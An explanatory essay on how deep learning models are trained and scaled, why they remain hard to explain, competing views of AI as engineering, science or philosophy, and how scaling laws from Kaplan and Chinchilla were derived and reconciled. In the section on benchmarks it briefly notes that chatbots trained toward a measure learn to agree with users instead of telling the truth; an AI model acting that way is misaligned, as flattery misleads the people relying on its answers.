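# Explaining deep learning and scaling up generative models

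## Generative models, scale-up and the questions left open

A generative model, such as a chatbot or image generator, is a computer program that produces text, images, sound or other data resembling the examples it learned from. Nearly all current ones use deep learning. Engineers set up a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps containing adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure adjusts those numbers, so engineers don't write the rules the program follows. Over the past decade, developers have scaled these networks up with more adjustable numbers, more data and more computation, and the models' abilities have grown with their size.

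Explanations have not kept pace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (Beisbart, 2026) notes that computer scientists still struggle to say why a system gives a particular output for a particular input, or why some models do so well on new data. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by fourteen theorists, predicts that a theory will arrive but concedes that practitioners train networks with methods that came largely from trial and error.

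### How a network learns

Simon and colleagues list four ingredients of a deep learning system. The architecture is the chain of arithmetic steps. It contains parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The data are the examples. The task takes the form of a loss, a single number that is high when the network does badly on the data and low when it does well. The learning rule specifies how to change the parameters so that the loss falls. In its simplest form, gradient descent, the rule is

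θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

Here θ stands for all the parameters and L for the loss. The gradient, ∇L, gives how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases slightly. The minus sign means the parameters move against the gradient, to reduce the loss. The learning rate, η, controls the step size.

A network with one parameter can illustrate the rule. Suppose the loss is (θ − 3)² and θ starts at 0, where the loss is 9 and the gradient is −6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves θ to 0.6 and reduces the loss to 5.76. The second moves θ to 1.08 and reduces the loss to about 3.69. With a learning rate of 1.1, the first step overshoots to 6.6, and the loss rises to 12.96 and keeps rising with every further step. A real network has billions of parameters, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient for all of them in one pass. Developers usually compute it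 on a batch of examples rather than the whole dataset, so each step follows a somewhat noisy estimate.

What a network learns to do depends heavily on its training task. For language models the basic task is next-token prediction. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes Apertus, a family of open Swiss models whose original list had 131,072 entries. The network reads a stretch of text and assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over the batch. A network that spread its probability evenly over the Apertus list would have a loss of about 11.8. One that gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 on that token. Training on trillions of tokens is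 feasible because the text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. To write, the program draws a token from the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

The same next-token loss works for images and audio as well as text. Xu and colleagues converted images and audio into tokens, adding 131,072 codes for images and 4,096 for sound, and used a single next-token objective for all three.

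Many image generators are trained on a different task, removing noise. Random noise Z of strength σ is added to a clean image X₀, giving X = X₀ + σZ. The network receives the noisy image and the noise level and has to predict the clean image, and the loss is the squared difference between its prediction and the original. Developers often have the network predict the noise instead. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes both versions, which are equivalent because subtracting the noise from the noisy image leaves the clean one. A tutorial, *Diffusion Models to Enhance the Resolution of Microscopy Images* (2024), points out that the same image appears many times during training but with different noise each time, so the network has to learn to handle every noise level.

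A program can make new pictures by running a denoising network repeatedly, starting from pure noise. A single pass would give a blurry picture, because many different clean images could lie behind heavy noise, and the estimate with the lowest squared error is their average. At each step, the program moves the image a small part of the way towards the network's estimate, lowers the noise level to match, and runs the network again on the result. The estimate becomes sharper as the noise falls. Under the update rule in *How much is a noisy image worth?* (2024), lowering the noise level by a tenth moves the image a tenth of the way to the current estimate.

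Neither loss has a term for grammar, arithmetic or perspective. A language model somehow learns to handle French verbs by being trained to predict the next token. Users also need the model to generalise, which means doing well on inputs that were not in the training data, and a low training loss does not guarantee this.

### What scale-up involves

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published nearly everything about it. The larger version has 32 billion parameters (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Its main phase of training, pretraining, used 5.5 trillion tokens in batches of about 8 million, so every parameter was updated just under 700,000 times. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives roughly 10²⁴ for Olmo 3. The work took 512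 specialised processors (GPUs) nine and a half days, then 1,024 of them another 35. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the first finished reasoning model, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million.

Hyperparameters are numbers that developers choose before training starts, rather than numbers the model learns. They include the learning rate, the batch size, the number of layers and the width of each layer. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the learning rate rose over the first 2,000 steps to a peak of 0.0006 and then declined along a smooth curve. For the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family, the peak was 0.0003. Ettinger and colleagues call it unintuitive that the bigger model has the higher rate, and say that its bigger batches partly compensate.

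In post-training, which follows pretraining, developers train the model further on worked answers, on preferences between answers and on problems with checkable solutions. The Olmo team wrote that they had to find the right settings for this by experiment, because the theory of post-training, and of reinforcement learning (training by reward) in particular, is less developed. For the first stage of post-training, they tried four learning rates side by side, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rate they assume elsewhere, the search cost about $74,000. This is a rare, rough estimate of what a gap in theory costs, although it covers only one stage of one model, and the search also produced the model that the team went on to use.

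### Why full access is not enough

Developers keep some information about these systems secret. Xu and colleagues note that the most capable language models are available only through their owners' interfaces, and that even developers who publish the weights typically withhold the data and the code. But secrecy cannot be the main reason these systems are poorly understood, because open models are puzzling too. The Olmo team released the training data, the code and every checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training). Using releases like this, *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) followed nine models through training, at intervals of roughly 20 billion tokens, to test ideas about the order in which skills emerge.

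"Nothing about the learning process is hidden," write Simon and colleagues. Anyone running the training can record every weight, gradient and intermediate value. Researchers also write the governing equations themselves, whereas in most complex systems they have to infer them from observation. Simon and colleagues say deep learning is hard to understand because it is complex. The parameters act on one another, the effects are not proportional to the causes, and the data have a structure that nobody has managed to characterise simply. The number of parameters adds to the difficulty. A person reading Olmo 3's weights at one per second would need about a thousand years and would learn very little from them.

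Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, stated this difficulty more precisely. Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and people understand those lines. But the trained network also has millions of weights, and someone could inspect them all and still be unable to say how it tells a cat from a dog. They attribute this to compressibility, or whether knowledge can be reduced to a few rules. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at noughts and crosses, but nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go well. There may not be one, because what a strong player knows consists of a vast number of particulars. Much of what a network has to know about the world also consists of particulars that no principle yields, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns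 hold them.

I̶f this is right, no short description is likely to do the network's job as well as the network does.

A short description can still capture some properties of the network, such as its average error, just as temperature and pressure describe a gas without giving the position of any atom. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this comparison applies to brains, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and each brain cell has its own history. Simon and colleagues think it holds for much of deep learning, as long as the questions are about aggregates and not particular weights.

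### Four things an explanation could be

The complaint that nobody understands why deep learning works can therefore mean several things, and progress on one may not help much with the others.

Scaling laws are the main example of a law that predicts results in deep learning. They are fitted formulas that give the loss from model size, data and compute. Such a law can be accurate and useful without explaining why it holds, as Kepler's laws of planetary motion were before Newton. The open question is why the exponents in these formulas have the values they do. No existing theory can reliably calculate them in advance for realistic models.

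Simon and colleagues hope for a deeper theory that explains how training changes a network's weights. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with the physics of moving bodies. Parts of it exist for simplified networks. For example, the training equations can be solved exactly for a network with no nonlinear steps and suitable starting weights, and the solution shows that the network learns the strongest patterns in the data first. Realistic networks often behave similarly, learning simpler functions before more complicated ones, but the mathematics for them is not exact. Open questions include why elaborate learning rules such as Adam and Muon consistently beat plain gradient descent at training large language models.

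Explaining what a trained model does with a particular sentence requires an account of what the network computes internally, which mechanistic interpretability tries to provide. Researchers look for features, which are internal signals that stand for something recognisable, and for circuits, which are the connections through which features combine. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that such an account is worth having even when the model's outputs can be observed, because people usually want to know what the model would do in new settings or after further training. The field still lacks an agreed mathematical definition of a feature.

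Finally, researchers can study a model's behaviour, including what it can do, what sort of character it displays and what goals it appears to pursue. They can do this by giving it tasks and watching how it responds, without examining the network's internals. They may end up with a reliable description and still not know where the behaviour came from. In MIT Technology Review's 2024 article *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why*, Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then on secondment to OpenAI, said that even in hindsight it was hard to say exactly why certain capabilities emerged when they did, and the question remains open.

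Simon and colleagues compare these studies to older sciences. Learning mechanics would be the physics of deep learning, mechanistic interpretability its biology, and the study of capabilities, personality and goals its psychology. Predictive laws belong with the physics, since Simon and colleagues treat them as raw material for a theory of training. Each level has its own questions, and expertise at one level does not ensure expertise at another, just as a physicist is not necessarily a good judge of character.

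They also roughly liken the three levels to those the vision scientist David Marr proposed for any information-processing system: what it computes, by what procedure, and in what physical form. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) retells Marr's own example of bird flight, which can be explained by lift and the general principles of aerodynamics, or by feathers, muscles and bones. Both explanations are true, and neither replaces the other. The comparison fits deep learning only loosely, because Marr's bottom level concerns the material that carries out a computation, while learning mechanics concerns the process that produced the network. Evolution is arguably a closer parallel, and Simon and colleagues use it elsewhere when they suggest that the mechanisms inside a network may make most sense in light of how they arose.

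Gaps at all these levels may not be slowing the field down. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that methods that scale well often keep improving with enough data and compute, which has reduced the need for explanation. That may hold for a developer who wants a lower loss and has the resources to run the experiment. But a forecaster trying to predict what next year's models will do cannot run it yet, and a regulator deciding whether a model is safe to release may need to know about situations that no test has covered. How much a missing explanation holds people back therefore depends on their purpose.

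## AI as engineering, as empirical science and as philosophy

Researchers also disagree about what sort of activity AI is, which affects what they think still needs explaining. On the engineering view, AI is a craft, judged by whether its products work. On the empirical-science view, it is the experimental study of trained networks, and the goal is to learn their laws and mechanisms. On the philosophical view, progress or safety depends on conceptual questions that building and measuring do not answer. Many people hold more than one of these views, and some of the clearest accounts of the engineering view come from people who have doubts about it.

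### From provable methods to tinkering

Thomas Woodside, in an essay for readers without a technical background, says the word "AI" is a little like the word "today" because it has referred to different things at different times. In early AI, researchers used what they knew about a problem to work out every step of a program in advance. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, was a late product of that approach. Machine learning came next. A spam filter, for example, makes predictions from past messages, and its designers have to settle questions that often have no provable answer, such as how many messages are enough.

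Deep learning, which took off around 2012, went much further in this direction. When data satisfy the assumptions of linear regression, which fits a straight line to them, mathematicians can guarantee certain things about the result. Large networks have very few such guarantees, so the case for using one on a task has to rest on evidence that it does the task well. Woodside adds that engineers often choose an architecture simply because it works and debug large networks partly by guesswork.

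Training also came to require far more compute. Woodside puts a decision tree from 2001, a simple model that sorts cases by a series of questions, at 0.06 petaFLOPs (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations). AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 470 petaFLOPs, and a researcher could train it on one PC. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took more than 200 million petaFLOPs and cost several million dollars. The skills researchers needed also changed. Language researchers used to rely on statistics and linguistics, but much of that expertise is of no use for large models built on the transformer, the architecture that replaced earlier designs after 2017.

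Builders of early AI also improvised, so this history is a bit too neat. In *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett recalls a linguist mocking an ad hoc fix, or kludge, in a language program. Provable methods belonged mostly to the statistical machine learning that came before deep learning, but early AI did have code that its programmers could read.

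### Testing in place of understanding

Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes the same change in more detail in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*. He divides rigor into three kinds. Conceptual rigor is clarity about basic terms and assumptions, such as what "intelligence" means. Epistemic rigor turns findings into scientific knowledge that other people can reproduce and that theory can predict and explain. Operational rigor means making a system perform reliably in use, through testing, monitoring and sturdy design.

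Every engineering field needs operational rigor. Aircraft designers test their aircraft, but they already know from theory roughly how an aircraft must behave. Doctors know less about why many treatments work and rely more on trials. In deep learning, theory rules out few of the ways a system might behave or fail, and Nguyen concludes that operational rigor "substitutes for" prior understanding.

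The main instrument is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring. Benchmarks let developers compare two methods without being able to explain either, keep the one that scores higher, scale it up and repeat. Few other fields can work this way. Doctors can't ethically or practically try thousands of variants on patients, and physicists and traditional engineers mostly improve a design by hand, guided by theory. Theory also lags in AI because researchers make the objects they study, and each generation of models brings new abilities and failures before anyone has explained the old ones. This is how Nguyen explains why AI has progressed quickly while its theory remains weak.

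He doesn't think the imbalance is inevitable. Older symbolic programs followed explicit rules, so people could trace every step, but the programs broke down outside narrow settings. Statistical methods had mathematical guarantees, but bigger models tended to overfit, fitting accidents of their training data and doing worse on new data. Deep learning lacks most of these guarantees, but its models improve with size. A future approach might shift the balance again.

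Nguyen's account seems right about the speed of progress, but it doesn't explain why scaling up works. A fast loop of building and scoring let developers discover that it works. Classical statistics led people to expect that bigger networks would fail to generalise, and if they had, the loop would have achieved little.

On the engineering view, a high score is a success only if the performance carries over to real use, and it may not. Image classifiers recognised cows much more readily on grass than on a beach because they had partly learned to recognise the grass. A benchmark's questions may have leaked into the training data. Small changes in the choice of tasks can change how methods rank. Once developers train towards a measure, the model may score well without serving the measure's purpose, as when chatbots learn to agree with users instead of telling them the truth.

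Some critics object on engineering grounds. In *Do We Need A Theory of AI?*, published in Communications of the ACM, the physicist Adriano Barra describes designers trying different numbers of neurons until the network works. He says, without giving figures, that a theory could save a lot of electricity. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, also interviewed for the article, is more worried that there is no theory of how a system can operate successfully in a dangerous and open world. Better search methods could reduce the waste Barra describes without any theory, but Dietterich's concern is harder to address by testing, because an open world contains situations that nobody thought to test.

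### Trained networks as objects of study

The view of AI as an empirical science is older than deep learning. In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon argued that every new machine and every new program is an experiment. Building one, they wrote, "poses a question to nature", and researchers get the answer by watching it run.

Newell and Simon thought programs were especially good subjects for experiment because people had designed them and could inspect them. If a theorem prover got lost among too many possibilities, researchers didn't have to build a hundred copies and collect statistics. They could find the flaw by reading the program after a few runs, then try again. Deep learning also relies on trial and error, but researchers can't easily read the networks they train.

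Newell and Simon defined success as finding short, general statements about the nature of what they were studying, like the cell doctrine in biology, plate tectonics in geology and the germ theory of disease. Germ theory helped doctors know what sort of cause to look for, even though many diseases do not come from germs. Newell and Simon proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis. A physical symbol system is a machine that combines symbols into larger structures and runs processes that create, change and destroy those structures. The hypothesis holds that any system with general intelligence is a physical symbol system, and that any such system, if large enough, could be organised to show general intelligence. They stressed that evidence could prove the hypothesis false.

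Language models are probably the best test of the hypothesis so far, and the result is unclear. A network's weights and internal signals do not look much like symbol structures, which counts against the claim that intelligence requires them. But the network runs on an ordinary computer, which comes close to meeting the definition of a symbol system. Newell and Simon, however, were making a claim about the design of intelligent machines, not just that computers can run them. Some of the network's internal features might also turn out to work as symbols. A determined defender can usually find symbols at some level, so it is hard to say what result would refute the hypothesis.

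Simon and colleagues take a similar attitude to trained networks, and they propose learning mechanics as a way to find the laws. They advise newcomers to value understanding over record scores, and warn that adding an engineering benefit to a scientific paper usually dilutes the science without much affecting practice. They also expect the science to become useful eventually. Steam engines preceded and helped motivate thermodynamics, which went on to explain far more than engines.

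Simon and colleagues argue that networks of different designs often end up alike. This is their reply to the objection that networks are manufactured products that change every year, so any law about them could soon stop applying. Researchers gave the same starting noise to image generators with two different architectures, a transformer and a U-Net, and got nearly identical pictures. Internal representations in language models and vision models also grow more alike as the models get larger and better. This second finding is less certain because, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge, it depends on how researchers measure similarity. If it holds up, a law found in this year's models has a fair chance of applying to next year's.

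Nguyen finds that deep learning so far has only a few results that extend reliably beyond the conditions in which researchers found them. His main examples are scaling laws and the theory of very wide networks. He contrasts this with physics, where the gravity that acts on the ground also keeps the Moon in orbit. By the standards of the empirical-science view, deep learning is therefore at an early stage, however good its products are.

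### Questions that building may not answer

In the late 1970s Dennett claimed that AI shares with the theory of knowledge a very general question, "how is knowledge possible?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* disputes this claim on the grounds that AI deals only with minds a computer could have, while philosophers can also ask whether thinking is computation at all. Dennett had anticipated this objection. He argued that any proper psychology has to explain the mind mechanically, and that an ordinary computer can carry out any mechanical procedure. The entry replies that mathematicians have defined machines more powerful than ordinary computers, and the mind might be one. This reply shows that philosophy of mind has a wider scope than AI, but not that Dennett was wrong about which question AI researchers were working on.

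Dennett's point about method has lasted better. He observed that philosophers are hardly ever surprised by their own thought experiments, while AI researchers are often disappointed by theirs because the idea has to run on a computer. When someone argues that a thing is impossible, philosophers respond with more argument, and AI researchers respond "Build it and see". One of his examples was the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who considered programming a machine with all the background information that a sophisticated person has. Putnam thought there was so much of it that formalising it would take generations of researchers and was probably impossible. Nobody did formalise it, but language models acquired a great deal of it through pretraining on trillions of tokens, a method that Putnam's argument had not ruled out.

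But this success is less useful to Dennett's philosophers than he hoped. In most of the programs he discussed, the programmer had to specify how the machine would store and use knowledge, so a working program was itself a possible answer to the question of how knowledge is possible. A working language model shows that a machine can answer questions about the world, but researchers still have to work out from its weights how it does so.

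The physicist David Deutsch put far more weight on philosophy in *Creative Blocks*, an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a program with every mental ability characteristic of people. He argued that AGI must be possible because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical object, and brains are physical objects. Yet he thought bad philosophy had kept the field from making any progress in sixty years.

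According to Deutsch, people are different because they create new explanations, by guessing and then criticising their guesses. He took this account of knowledge from the philosopher Karl Popper, and thought that without it nobody could begin to say what an AGI program should do. He compared the idea of a machine that turns experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas to treating infections by balancing the bodily humours. He also thought the solution could be quite small, with perhaps only one idea missing. He reasoned that humans can create explanations and apes can't, so the information needed must lie in the few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA.

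Events since 2012 have weakened this argument. Developers have made general-purpose systems largely by the method Deutsch dismissed, training them first on examples and then with rewards. Beisbart lists some of the results of machine learning. A Google model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 OpenAI said that a system of 10,000 AI agents had proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down, though the result is still disputed. Deutsch could reply that people chose these problems, and that proving a theorem is different from explaining something about the world. That reply would preserve his definition of a person, but not the claim that developers could make no progress without Popper's philosophy.

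The argument from DNA is also weak. A small genetic change can make a brain grow larger, and human brains are roughly three times the size of chimpanzee brains, so the genetic evidence fits scaling up at least as well as it fits a missing idea.

A more modest version of the philosophical view is more convincing. Nguyen notes that one group of researchers called GPT-4 an early, incomplete AGI, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, said that AI systems were not as smart as a house cat. The researchers were judging the range of tasks the model could do, while LeCun was judging planning, reasoning and understanding of the world. More test scores would not have settled the disagreement, because the two sides were using one word for different abilities. Nguyen doubts that a universal definition of intelligence is available, and thinks that conceptual work mainly makes such disputes more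 precise.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, drew a related contrast in 2022 between two approaches to AI safety, which he called Engineering and Philosophy. People who take the Engineering approach start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious, or minor but likely to grow. People who take the Philosophy approach think about very advanced systems that don't exist yet. They are willing to use thought experiments such as Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which converts everything it can reach into them.

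The Engineering and Philosophy camps both consider misaligned objectives an important problem, Engineering because of cases like Facebook's recommendation system and Philosophy because of general arguments about goals. They disagree on how much to worry about systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions. The Engineering side treats self-driving cars as a central example. Many on the Philosophy side expect more data to fix the cars, and worry more about situations where people could not provide the right answers even in principle.

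Steinhardt's Engineering approach is broader than the engineering view, because it includes experiments on current models as well as getting products to work. He started out mostly on the Engineering side and moved partway towards Philosophy on empirical grounds. Machine learning systems have repeatedly changed qualitatively as they grew, which is a reason to expect some failures that no present system shows. Thought experiments are one way to look for them. He still thought that people on the Philosophy side undervalue data, and that findings about current systems carry over to future ones surprisingly well.

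Nguyen reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He thinks good tests may be enough for building more capable systems, but alignment depends on what a system must not do and on whether it keeps its intended objective outside its training conditions. Deciding which behaviour is unacceptable is a conceptual matter, and past test results cannot show directly what will happen in conditions unlike the tests. He therefore thinks the ordering that worked for capability is wrong for alignment.

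### What would count as an explanation

Philosophers of science disagree about what counts as an explanation, which affects what researchers could hope to find. On an older account associated with Carl Hempel, explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and the starting conditions. But deducibility alone doesn't distinguish an explanation from the same calculation done in reverse. A scaling law seems to qualify as an explanation on Hempel's account, since anyone who knows a model's size and amount of data can calculate its loss. The same formula also gives the size from the loss and the amount of data, yet a low loss doesn't explain why a model has 32 billion parameters.

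Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver offered a different account in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000). They argued that explaining a behaviour means describing the parts and activities that regularly produce it and how they are organised. For example, one nerve cell signals to another by releasing a chemical that crosses a gap and binds to the second cell. In a neural network, the parts would be features and the activities would be the operations by which circuits combine them. Simon and colleagues say that mechanistic interpretability researchers generally assume something like this, and also that the circuits together carry out algorithms that people can at least partly understand.

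Networks are harder to divide up than cells. Nguyen points out that people in a mature science usually know which level a question belongs to, but a strange answer from a network might come from a few neurons, the interaction of several layers, the training procedure or the data. Several accounts may fit the same behaviour, and researchers often think of them only after seeing it. Experiments can narrow the choice. If a researcher suppresses a supposed part and the output changes as one account predicted, the result supports that account over any that predicted a different output.

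Even a correct description of a trained network's mechanism would explain only how the network produces an answer, not why training gave rise to that mechanism. Some good explanations also don't refer to parts. The central limit theorem, one of Nguyen's examples, explains why averages of many independent measurements tend to form a bell curve, regardless of what the measured things are made of. An explanation of why large networks generalise could be of this kind.

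In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, published online in 2019, the philosopher of science Emily Sullivan argues that opacity matters less than people think when scientists use a network to learn about a phenomenon. She thinks the main obstacle is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, which she calls link uncertainty. There is strong evidence of this kind for a network that classifies skin lesions, because dermatologists already have good reasons to connect a lesion's appearance with disease. The evidence is much weaker for a network that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs, since it may be picking up grooming or the style of the photograph. Both networks are equally opaque, so opacity can't explain the difference between them.

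Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022) that whether Sullivan is right depends on what "understanding" means. They think she is right in a weak sense of the word, but that her claim is then modest. In the stronger sense, which requires being able to explain the phenomenon, they argue that scientists also need to understand the network, because otherwise they can't get the explanation out of it.

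AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, is a good case for comparing the two positions. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, and Beisbart reports that a high fraction of them are highly accurate when biologists compare them with data. Biologists therefore have good reason to believe its next prediction, whether or not they understand how the network works, but they can't learn from its accuracy why a given protein takes the shape it does. Sullivan's argument works well for deciding what to rely on, and Räz and Beisbart seem right that a reliable predictor doesn't by itself provide an explanation.

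### A model that compares 9.11 with 9.9

In July 2024, users of OpenAI's forum discussed a model's incorrect answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Nguyen cites the mistake as an example of how uneven AI ability is, since AI systems can also solve research-level mathematics problems.

A developer who treats this as an engineering problem would first measure how often the model misjudges which of two decimals is larger. The test has to include pairs with unequal numbers of decimal places, because pairs like 9.11 and 9.90 would never reveal the error. The developer could then train the model on more decimals or have it pass such questions to a calculator. If the repaired model gets all 1,000 test questions right, its true error rate on questions like those is probably below 0.3 per cent. The developer would still want to check whether the repair works when the numbers appear deep inside a contract,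 or when the model fails to recognise that a question requires the calculator.

Even if the repair works, a scientist would want to know why the model made the mistake. It might read the digits after the point as a whole number, and 11 is more than 9. It might follow the convention for software versions, in which 9.11 comes after 9.9. Or it might treat the numbers as dates in September. If dates are the cause, the model should do better at comparing 9.45 with 9.9, because there is no 45 September. It should still make the mistake if it is reading the digits as whole numbers. If the cause is the software convention, writing "metres" after each number should help. The scientist could then look inside the network for the signal responsible, suppress it and see whether the answer changes. A theorist of training would also ask why the training text produced this habit and whether a larger model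 would lose it.

A philosopher could accept all of these results and still ask whether the repaired model understands numbers. Nguyen sets out several standards for understanding. On a behaviourist standard, reliably correct answers are enough. On a functionalist one, it matters whether the model works through place value or has memorised many comparisons. Others hold that understanding requires some connection to the world, such as to lengths that someone could measure. The correct answer also depends on the context, because 9.11 is the later version if the person is asking about software. Deutsch would presumably set a harder test by asking whether a model that had never seen decimal notation could invent it and explain what it was good for.

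## How scaling laws predict results that nobody can yet explain

By fitting a scaling law to the losses of smaller models, a developer can forecast a larger model's average loss quite accurately before paying to train it. Companies have used scaling laws to decide how to spend very large training budgets. But no theory can predict whether a larger model will stop ranking 9.11 above 9.9, and researchers have several conflicting explanations of why scaling laws work.

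### Forecasting a large model from small ones

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The loss fell along a power law as they increased the parameters, the data or the compute, which means that multiplying one of these by a fixed factor also multiplied the loss by a fixed factor. Doubling the number of parameters, for example, multiplied the loss by about 0.95, whether the model was small or large. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3 per cent of one with 48 narrower layers.

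Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, popularised the formula that most later work uses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model with unlimited training would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on too little text. To find the five constants, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then used a program to find the constants that brought the formula closest to the models' final losses.

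Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, so on a fixed compute budget a bigger model has to train on less text. The loss formula gives the best model size for that budget, at which one per cent more parameters would reduce the loss by the same amount as one per cent more tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues also found the best model size without the formula. They chose nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. At each budget, a mid-sized model had the lowest loss, because the smallest models had too few parameters and the largest were trained on too little text. A line through these lowest points gave the best size for budgets they had not tried. They extended the line almost 200-fold, from their largest budget of 3 × 10²¹ operations to the 5.76 × 10²³ operations that their company, DeepMind, had used to train an earlier model called Gopher.

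Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that it was much too big for the compute used to train it, and estimated that the best size was 40 to 70 billion parameters. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

Anyone with a calculator can repeat the comparison. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, and refitted the formula:

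L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Unavoidable loss | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
| Predicted loss | 1.9996 | 1.9739 |

Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss by 0.031, while its additional training text lowers it by 0.057. The net reduction of 0.026 means that Chinchilla typically gives the correct next token about 2.6 per cent more probability than Gopher does. By the 6ND rule, Chinchilla also used about 17 per cent more compute, although Hoffmann and colleagues count the two budgets as equal. Cutting its training to 1.2 trillion tokens would make the compute equal and still leave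 its predicted loss 0.021 below Gopher's.

Matching Chinchilla by making Gopher bigger would have taken a great deal of compute. The formula predicts that a model trained on 300 billion tokens would need about 2.2 trillion parameters to reach Chinchilla's loss. For Chinchilla's compute budget, it predicts that the best combination is 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, very close to what the team chose.

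The models used to fit these constants had at most about 16 billion parameters, so both columns of the table are extrapolations. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the two models on the Pile, a large collection of many kinds of text, and Chinchilla had the lower loss on every part of it, as predicted. The test was imperfect because Chinchilla also used a slightly different learning rule and token list, and its larger dataset may have contained more of the test text.

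### Two sets of advice from similar experiments

Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had used much the same method and recommended something quite different. For a tenfold increase in compute, they advised making the model 5.5 times bigger and using 1.8 times as much data, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues advised multiplying both by about 3.2. The gap widens with scale. For a thousandfold increase, Kaplan's rule gives a model about 155 times bigger trained on 6.5 times as much data, while Hoffmann's multiplies both by about 32.

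Developers followed the first rule. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, yet all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. They were also expensive to run, because generating each token takes compute in proportion to the model's size.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found out why Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams disagreed. They reproduced the Kaplan experiment and then removed its suspected faults one at a time, in more than 900 training runs. They tracked the exponent for how fast the best model size grows with compute. Hoffmann's team had found about 0.5. Kaplan's team had found 0.88 in their raw results and 0.73 after correcting for batch size. Porian and colleagues got 0.84 on a dataset of web pages before they removed any faults.

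The first error was that Kaplan and colleagues left out the computation in the network's last layer, which turns its internal signals into a probability for every token. This layer makes up a larger share of a smaller model, so leaving it out understated the compute by about 10 per cent for the largest models and 90 per cent for the smallest. Including it lowered the exponent to 0.71.

The next factor was the warm-up, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate rises to its peak. Kaplan and colleagues had given every model the same warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens. For the smallest models, this was longer than the optimal length of the whole training run, so they had to train for too long to finish it. Matching the warm-up to each model's size lowered the exponent to 0.60.

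Finally, all the models had used the same batch size of about half a million tokens. With batches that large, a small model on a small compute budget trains for only a few hundred steps, which is probably too few. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the learning rate and one setting of the Adam learning rule separately for each model size, and reached 0.50.

Hoffmann and colleagues gave good advice but were wrong about why the earlier advice was bad. They thought the Kaplan team had erred by not matching the decline of the learning rate to the length of each run. Porian and colleagues found that correcting this moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and their final result of 0.50 came from runs in which the learning rate did not decline at all.

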